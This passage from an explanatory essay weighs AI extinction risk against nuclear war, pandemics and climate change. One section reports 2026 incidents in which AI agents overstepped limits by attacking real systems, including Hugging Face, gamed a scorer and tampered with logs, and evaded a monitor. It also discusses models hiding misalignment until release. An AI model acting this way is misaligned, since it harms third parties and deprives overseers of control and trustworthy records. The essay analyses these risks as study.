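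Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Hubinger's figure was also a personal view, and Anthropic hasn't adopted it. In August, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe started by its AI systems as low, but said it was "less confident" of this than before, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* (2026).

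Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a far more alarming claim than Carlsmith's revised estimate, though the figures look the same. Ten percent over Hubinger's ten years is about 1% a year, but over Carlsmith's 48 years, from 2022 to 2070, it is about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's figure is also for human extinction, which is only one of the outcomes that Carlsmith's covers.

Researchers at the laboratories see models and internal results long before the public does, so their views on how fast AI is advancing deserve attention. They have no such advantage in predicting how governments will react, or whether a hostile system could kill the last survivors. They are also a selected group, like Carlsmith's friends, since people often go into alignment research because they already worry about AI. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, Hubinger's can't be checked step by step. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10–20%,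 has said that anyone who gives such estimates is making "a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both close to going public. A company might well profit from a reputation for building something very powerful. But marketing is a poor explanation for what Coxon said, since Coxon had just left and was accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly.

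### Agents that reached outside systems

Coxon said that recent incidents had helped to persuade him to speak out. The most serious happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Many AI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating and found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, put the number of agents at about 1,200. In a case of proxy gaming, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs.

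Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, all in security tests. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake let them reach real systems, and they broke into some. In one case the model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran that case from the same point, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped only by chance. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. In July Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but after a closer look it also blamed the models for behaving recklessly and for tending to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

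A mistaken internet connection doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test for which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

These cases are good evidence that developers' control over their systems is already unreliable. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The company didn't find an incident from January until August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. If a model can escape detection without trying to fool its overseers, they should expect more trouble from a model that is trying to fool them.

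The cases provide much weaker evidence about extinction. The developers had switched off the usual safeguards and told the models to attack something. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight. The OpenAI agents did work together and try to alter records, but apparently to get a better score. Nothing in either company's incidents shows that an AI system could keep control of anything important once people were determined to take it back. The incidents make the third claim in Carlsmith's chain, that companies will release systems with dangerous tendencies, more believable, but they provide very little evidence for the fifth.

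Security experts tend to see a familiar problem that now moves faster. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He acknowledged that alignment looks much harder than his own work. One investigator of the OpenAI case was more alarmed, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

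These two views could be hard to test against each other. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after its release because the risk of being caught would outweigh the possible gain. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that training had improved or that the models had learned to wait. Anthropic already encountered a mild version of this problem when it re-created the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Two newer models did harm much less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so the experiment couldn't show what they would do if they believed the target was real.

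## The case for ranking nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as high or higher

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance to his first claim, that by 2070 people will be able to build dangerous AI systems at an affordable price. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so a similar argument about them would not need this step. Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people within a few years, and the planet is already measurably warmer. People who rank these dangers as high as AI or higher trust such evidence more than predictions about systems that nobody has built.

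Even studies that treat AI as a serious risk have little data on it. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the Lancet commission's figures for malicious AI are theoretical, because no such attack has happened on a global scale. The Global Challenges Foundation's risk report for 2026 covers five threats, including climate change and weapons of mass destruction. According to Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), the report's section on AI is about the use of AI in military decisions.

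### Nuclear accidents and close calls

The Lancet commission counted 22 nuclear accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through several of the steps that lead to detonation. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

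Twenty-one close calls in 63 years is one every three years. Suppose that each had the same chance q of ending in nuclear war, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all of them without a war was then

(1 − q)^21

which is 81% if q is 1%, 34% if q is 5% and 11% if q is 10%. The world's survival so far therefore doesn't tell us whether q is nearer 1% or 5%, but the difference matters a great deal for the future. At the same rate, another century would bring about 33 close calls. The chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 28% if q is 1%, and about 82% if q is 5%.

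These are illustrations, not forecasts. Some close calls were much more dangerous than others, governments may have kept some secret, and most of the period fell during the Cold War. A nuclear war could also end after a few explosions. But the record shows that people and machines have repeatedly made the kind of mistake that could start a nuclear war, and nobody has comparable evidence about an AI takeover.

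### Arsenals after New START

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimated that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 54 fewer than a year earlier. The total fell only because there were fewer retired warheads. Military stockpiles, the warheads that armed forces could use, grew by 131 to 9,745. Russia added 91, China 20, and India and North Korea 10 each. SIPRI also reports that all nine countries are modernising their arsenals. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, according to Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026).

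New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but both governments said they still kept to the limits.

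President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. American officials wanted a treaty that included China, which refuses to limit its much smaller arsenal, while Russia wanted to include Britain and France. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

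*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the limits under current conditions. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks. Blinova writes for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and even if the account is accurate, such a statement doesn't limit anyone's weapons.

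How a nuclear war could happen is well understood, but its worst consequences aren't. The UN General Assembly has set up a panel of 21 scientists to study them, with a final report due in 2027, according to *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, a joint editorial by medical journals. Someone who ranks nuclear war first relies on good evidence that it could happen and much less certain estimates of how many people would survive.

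### Pandemics and climate change

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of humanity, though estimates vary widely. Smallpox killed around 300 million in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19* (Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar, 2026) gives an official count of more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

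These numbers show that natural pandemics can kill on an enormous scale, but also that even the worst fell far short of causing human extinction. Of these four, only the Black Death may have met the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, which is killing a tenth of all people within five years.

People could also release a disease, deliberately or by accident. Broad and Metz point out that governments hesitate to use biological weapons because the victim could retaliate. Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, though. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building, and in 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk.

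The evidence that climate change is harmful is much stronger than the evidence that it is an existential threat. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments fully met their pledges. The previous year's projections were 3.1°C and 2.6 to 2.8°C, though part of the decrease came from a change in method. These figures are well below the 4.4°C that the Lancet commission used as its worst case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*.

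Climate change is already killing people. The 2025 Lancet Countdown, an annual report on climate and health, estimated that heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. The report also included new measures of deaths from extreme heat and wildfire smoke, according to ENN's *Conflict, Climate Change and Public Health*. Heatwaves killed people long before climate change, so not all heat deaths are due to it, but the number is rising.

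A government that wanted to save lives in the next decade would have good reason to rank climate change above an AI takeover, but that doesn't make climate change the greater existential risk. Broad and Metz report that Ord, in a recent blog post, judged that the risk of a climate catastrophe was falling and the risk of a nuclear one was rising. He saw no clear trend for pandemics or AI.

### An escaped virus and an escaped AI

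Etzioni called it "no contest" when he compared an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions with a virus that does the same. Viruses have escaped before, and they can spread without electricity, money or anyone's cooperation. An AI system would have to act in the physical world, which is harder than breaking into computers. Eric Xing, the machine learning professor who criticised Soares's argument, also has a doctorate in microbiology. He told CNN, in the report Scripps News carried, that making a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. He said blueprints for chemical weapons are already online, but laws and controls on materials keep most people from making them.

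Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, thinks a virus and an AI could be parts of the same threat. Scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, so he finds it easy to imagine a much cleverer system tricking a scientist into building and releasing a virus. Controls on materials would still be an obstacle, but a smaller one if the scientist following the system's advice had permission to buy those materials.

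Benthall replies that the virus is still the direct hazard in such a story. If someone could eventually design it without AI, then AI only makes it arrive sooner, and a government that took the danger seriously would invest in epidemiology and public health regardless of what happened in AI. That is a good argument for those investments, but timing also matters, because a virus that arrives ten years earlier may come before the vaccines that could stop it.

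### What the events of 2026 changed

Etzioni also said that "We are very far away" from a dangerous escape. Whether that is still true depends on which ability he meant. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Scribner says AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting being shut down.

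The report came out before the July attack on Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents can coordinate an attack on a real company without step-by-step human direction. But the agents had been told to hack something, and they didn't stop people from shutting them down, so the attack doesn't disprove the claim that people can still stop AI.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found the same three-step argument behind the two best-known predictions of 2025, the *AI 2027* scenario and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In this argument, AI improves itself in an intelligence explosion, the explosion produces superintelligence, and the superintelligence has lethally wrong goals. Sceptics could reasonably call all three steps remote in 2025. The first looks less remote after Hubinger's comments on self-improvement at Anthropic, but faster progress doesn't prove that an explosion will follow,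 because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Nobody has observed the other two steps.

Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to a discussion in MIT Technology Review still saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with its present abilities. Hubinger and Coxon would largely agree, since their fears concern future systems.

### Claims that nobody can test yet

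Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the argument. She told CNN that scientific claims resemble religious arguments unless they are falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. Engineers can check a story about AI seizing nuclear weapons if it is specific enough. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. But no fact about today's nuclear facilities could count against the scenario Soares described in response to this sort of objection. He told CNN that he worried about an AI that could start with almost nothing and make its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced.

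People who fear AI reply that human extinction can have no precedent, so we can't wait until we have observed an AI system killing everyone. This is correct, but it also applies to extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic. Scientists have observed many of the steps that would lead to those outcomes, such as burning cities and the spread of new diseases, but only early steps for AI, such as computer break-ins.

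Khlaaf's demand is easier to meet if it applies to the steps. Before anyone is in danger, researchers can test whether AI models will resist being shut down or can guide a beginner through making a virus, but the claim that "superintelligence would find a way" can't be falsified.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who dismiss the danger. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather affected the seals in its boosters. Engineers had warned their managers, who overruled them after pressure from NASA. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

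Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the whole species. It isn't obvious whether a flight corresponds to one training run, one year of AI development or one century, and these would give very different limits. But many AI researchers' estimates of the risk are so far above one in 10 million that the choice makes little practical difference.

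Price considers the objection that this rule would let anyone forbid anything by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price replies that we should rely on experts to tell us which disasters to take seriously, and that many leading AI scientists are worried about this one. If the alarm is false, though, unnecessary regulation could do more harm than reducing profits. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

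The rule shows only that a lack of evidence isn't enough to put AI last. It doesn't put AI first, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics could also be extremely destructive. Hammitt's observation that people fear new risks more than familiar ones has a similar limit. He told Broad and Metz that people think flying is more dangerous than driving, although it is safer. We know they are mistaken because we can count the crashes. There is nothing to count for extinction from AI, so we can't tell how much of the fear comes from unfamiliarity.

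### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most detailed alternative to predictions of superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing better methods, making useful products, and the much slower process of people and organisations adopting them. Factories, for instance, got the full benefit of electric power only after their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. Hospitals and power companies have even stronger reasons to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes could kill people and regulators would intervene.

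Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser. An AI system would need a lot of power to turn the world into paperclips, and people wouldn't give it that power unless it had already proved reliable in less important jobs. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at those jobs first. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks and disease, which would help even if they are wrong about misalignment.

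There are two serious replies. First, if a misaligned system can wait for the right moment to act, as Carlsmith fears, passing the small tests is poor evidence that it will pass the large one. Second, slow adoption by hospitals doesn't restrain a system inside the laboratory that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in their developer's own test, so no cautious customer or regulator had a chance to refuse them.

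Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an escaped system would still have to gain power against resistance from many people, firms and other AI systems. So the dispute is mostly about how much power extra intelligence can bring, and how quickly. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy in a few years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a single system could do terrible damage.

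### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms because it makes countries compete to develop AI, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly says that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the story also helps AI labs recruit "certain types of folks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

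According to Business Today, MIT Technology Review acknowledged that companies have an incentive to make AI sound world-changing, but said that warning people about catastrophe was not an obvious way to sell a product. Price argues that in any dispute about safety, people often attack the motives of those who give warnings, and that we should ignore these attacks unless they affect how credible the warning is.

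Motives are hard to infer from public statements. According to CNN, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its share sale that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and may face lawsuits if they leave one out, so the warning may reflect legal duty rather than a boast or a confession.

Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the movement in its early days at Oxford, had a different criticism. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event "in light of this story that has been told for more than a decade." If he is right, marketing can't fully explain the warnings, because many people believed in the danger long before they had anything to sell. But it also means they may see confirmation in events that others would find ambiguous, such as the July attack. Neither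 criticism shows whether the danger is real.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Some critics say that warnings about extinction do harm even when they are sincere. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts us from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI has many real risks but thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

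Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings have this effect on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. All participants then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

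The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people in every group considered more likely than an existential disaster. The one sign of a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

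*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study doesn't prove that, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading five headlines, whereas critics also worry about years of coverage and about what governments and foundations do. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for deepfakes.

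Some evidence suggests that governments were paying less attention to existential risk from AI before the warnings of 2026. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit on AI. Brookings supported this shift because resources were limited and it considered other AI risks more urgent, but it still wanted policymakers to understand the existential threat.

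Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health. Even someone who mainly fears extinction might therefore win more support for regulating AI by talking about jobs.

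## Whether each catastrophe could cause extinction or permanent collapse

Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. If a catastrophe killed 99% of the 8.3 billion people alive, 83 million would be left, about as many as live in Germany. If it killed 99.99%, 830,000 would be left. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. By that standard, deaths alone would cause extinction only if they exceeded 99.9999% of humanity.

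A permanent collapse of civilisation could follow from far fewer deaths, but only if something kept the survivors from ever rebuilding.

### Nuclear war and famine

When a nuclear warhead explodes over a city, its heat sets buildings alight, and the blast starts more fires in the wreckage. If there is enough to burn and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side and drives a column of smoke upwards. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere. But soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay there for years, because sunlight heats it and the warm air around it carries it higher. In what scientists call a nuclear winter, this soot blocks sunlight, so the ground cools, less rain falls and crops fail.

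*Extinction of the human species*, a review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, cites the 2022 estimates by Xia and colleagues of how many people would starve. They ran the soot from several imaginary wars through models of the climate, crops and fisheries. These are three of their cases:

| War | Warheads | Soot in the stratosphere | Fall in crop calories | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
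|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small bombs | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger bombs | 500 | 47 million tonnes | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States, Russia and other major powers | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each nuclear war scenario, famine threatens roughly ten to fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of those at risk of famine live in countries that took no part in the war. In the largest war, temperatures over the world's farmland fall by almost 15°C.

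The last column depends heavily on how people behave. It assumes that countries stop trading food, that stocks run out in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock. If countries instead shared all food equally, wasted none and fed all the grain to people, the same models show enough food for everyone after the 500-warhead war, rather than 2.5 billion people without food. That difference would come from trade and politics. Few people would expect equal sharing, since hundreds of millions go hungry today even though there is plenty of food.

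The models leave out some things that would make matters worse, such as fallout and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and some that would help, such as hardier crops and greenhouses.

### How much soot would rise

Other scientists doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan, from the fireballs to the effects on global climate. In their simulation, most of the soot never rose above the weather systems, and the cooling was small, brief and mostly around the Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares this work with an earlier study that predicted a global nuclear winter. It traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that each group expected.

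Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped the simulation too early. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reported further simulations with different amounts of fuel and argued that its simulated winds were light enough to allow a firestorm. It agreed that modeling the clouds would take more work.

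The clouds could matter a great deal, because water vapour condenses as moist air rises, releasing heat that pushes the smoke higher. In 2022 the atmospheric scientists Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that smoke from a firestorm needs this heat to reach the stratosphere, and they warned against relying on simulations of dry air. This weakens the reassuring result from Los Alamos, but only for cities that burn in firestorms, as Hiroshima did but Nagasaki didn't. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, one participant estimated that about a hundred firestorms might be enough to cause a serious nuclear winter.

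A simple formula shows why experts can disagree by so much:

soot in the stratosphere = A × F × b × e × u

Here A is the area that burns, F the fuel on each square kilometre, b the share of that fuel that burns, e the soot from each tonne burned, and u the share of the soot that rises above the weather. If a modeller set all five at twice their true values, the soot estimate would be 32 times too high, enough to turn 5 million tonnes into 150 million. Errors usually cancel out to some extent, but they might not if the modeller consistently assumed the worst case, such as every bomb hitting the part of a city with the most to burn.

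Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, and stayed there for months. This supports the part of the theory about sunlight lifting soot. But these fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee did not run models or estimate death tolls. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about how a war would unfold, how modern cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond, and that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the largest war in the table, partly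 because it expected each side to hold back about half its arsenal. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wants future research to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. If the first group is right, a country that destroyed its enemy's cities might starve itself even if nobody fired back, which would make a first strike less attractive. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement. That is a good reason to check their work, as Robock did, but we can't infer from it how high the smoke from a burning city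 would rise. Ross also accepts that neither side has been politically neutral and that many of the uncertainties are real.

Researchers disagree about whether a nuclear war would starve billions of people, but even the most pessimistic model leaves many survivors. In the largest war modeled, there is enough food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people. Australia does unusually well because its wheat still grows, though it would probably receive many refugees. Vermeer adds that the world's warheads couldn't hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and that burning cities would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

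Another RAND team, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), was less reassuring after studying six hazards for the US government. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, they wrote that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause human extinction, and that the war's indirect effects are harder to predict than the explosions. The models do not predict extinction, but nobody has tested them at anything close to this scale.

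### The worst case for climate change

How hot the Earth gets depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and how strongly the climate responds. A standard approximation for the eventual warming is

ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280)

where C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, 280 is roughly the level before industry, and S is the warming from each doubling, known as climate sensitivity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, considers a value of S between 2.5 and 4°C likely, according to *Extinction of the human species*. At 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, this gives 5.5 to 8.9°C. One model from 2019 also found that low clouds could break up at around that concentration, which would add another 8°C. The scientists who built it stressed that they were very uncertain.

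Warming of well over 10°C would be disastrous. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that, with 11 or 12°C of warming, most places where people now live would sometimes be too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself. But carbon dioxide has recently been rising by a little under 3 parts per million a year, and at that pace it would take about three centuries to reach 1,300 parts per million. Thawing permafrost and other feedbacks might shorten that time, while cleaner energy would lengthen it.

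*Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) calls extreme warming "dangerously unexplored". Scientists have studied low warming most because governments aim for it, even though much higher warming would do far more damage. The paper also argues that simple estimates of deaths from heat miss the main danger. In one high-emissions scenario, about two billion people would live in extremely hot places by 2070, including many in two nuclear-armed countries. If harvests failed there, war or the collapse of a government might kill more people than the heat.

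Kemp and colleagues make a persuasive case for more research, but a much weaker case that climate change could cause extinction. They identify ways in which warming could make other disasters worse, but don't work out how this would lead to the death of everyone. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%. That estimate presumably depends on emissions not rising sharply, and it has little bearing on later centuries.

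Most analysts doubt that warming could kill everyone, because it is slow and uneven. People can move, change their crops and build shelters over decades, and the far north and south would remain habitable in nearly all scenarios. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill concluded that the direct risk of extinction is very low. The economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that 4.1°C of warming by 2100 would cause about 83 million extra deaths over the century from changes in temperature alone, equal to about 1% of the people alive today.

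Species loss doesn't seem to lead to human extinction either. Kareiva and Carranza, whom the Cambridge review also cites, expect civilisation to survive barring something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. But a world with fewer pollinators, fish and forests would be poorer and less able to cope with a war or a pandemic.

### Natural and engineered pathogens

Epidemics have killed larger shares of a population than any war. By one estimate in the Cambridge review, diseases brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Yet infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

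To cause extinction, a natural disease would have to reach almost every community on Earth and kill, or make infertile, almost everyone it infected. Natural selection favours strains that spread, and a strain that kills its hosts very quickly may have fewer chances to infect others. Isolation also protects people. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and nobody there died of the influenza pandemic. In nearby Western Samoa, where a ship had brought the virus, about a fifth of the population died.

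Researchers usually rank engineered pathogens as a greater threat than natural ones because a designer isn't limited to traits that evolution would favour, and could combine dangerous properties that rarely occur together in nature. Someone could also release an engineered pathogen in many places at once. Biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use, so smaller groups may eventually be able to do what once took a government. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop these bacteria.

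Very few people want to kill everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in Tokyo's subway in 1995, came unusually close to wanting this, but it hoped its own members would survive. It also tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon. Governments have more skill than cults, but they have citizens they want to protect. An accident, or an attack that spreads further than intended, is therefore more plausible than deliberate extinction, though a pathogen that escaped by accident would probably not have been designed to reach even the most remote villages.

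Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence about the risk from laboratory accidents or deliberate engineering. Engineered pathogens therefore rank higher as an extinction risk mainly because nobody has found a firm limit on how bad they could be. Even pessimists often think extinction would require several pathogens, or one combined with another disaster.

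### Whether survivors could rebuild

Recovery is easier after a pandemic, which leaves farms and power stations intact. Within a few centuries of the Black Death, Europe was richer and more populous than before. Modern cities are more fragile in some ways, because they need constant deliveries of food and power. If frightened workers stayed at home, a city could become uninhabitable even if most of its residents were healthy.

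MacAskill thinks recovery from most catastrophes is likely and gives the example of Hiroshima, whose population returned to its earlier level by the late 1950s. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan and the world, which survivors of a global war would not have. They would have some advantages over their ancestors, such as libraries, domesticated crops and scrap metal that is easier to use than ore. They would also have less coal and oil within easy reach, because earlier generations have already dug up much of it. Whether a society could industrialise again without cheap fossil fuel is an open question, and it may be the best reason to fear that a collapse could be permanent.

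The survivors of a nuclear winter would first have to get through several years of darkness and cold. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans diets for the 150-million-tonne case from foods that need little sunlight or can grow in the cold. It acknowledges that much depends on how well industry and trade keep working. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers how New Zealand could feed itself with frost-resistant crops if all its trade stopped. The country is far from likely targets and normally exports a lot of food. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farmers would need another source of diesel.

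One disaster could also make another worse. A world recovering from nuclear war would be less able to stop a new disease, and a famine could weaken people just before an epidemic. Some past mass extinctions seem to have had several causes that reinforced one another over thousands of years. But ÓhÉigeartaigh considers human extinction "a very high bar" even for several of these threats combined.

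### RAND's test of extinction by AI

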